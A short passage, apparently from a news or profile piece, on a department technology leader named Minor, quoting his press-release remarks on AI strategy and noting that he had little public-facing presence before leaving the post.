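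In the December press release, he also called AI "a tool to catalyze progress" and said the strategy was about using it to "empower our workforce and drive innovation". In his statement on the March 2026 reorganization, he mentioned AI only as one of the services his office would provide.

No talk, interview or congressional testimony by Minor on AI appears to be public. When he left the post, FedScoop wrote that he had not "had a public-facing presence" as the department's technology leader.
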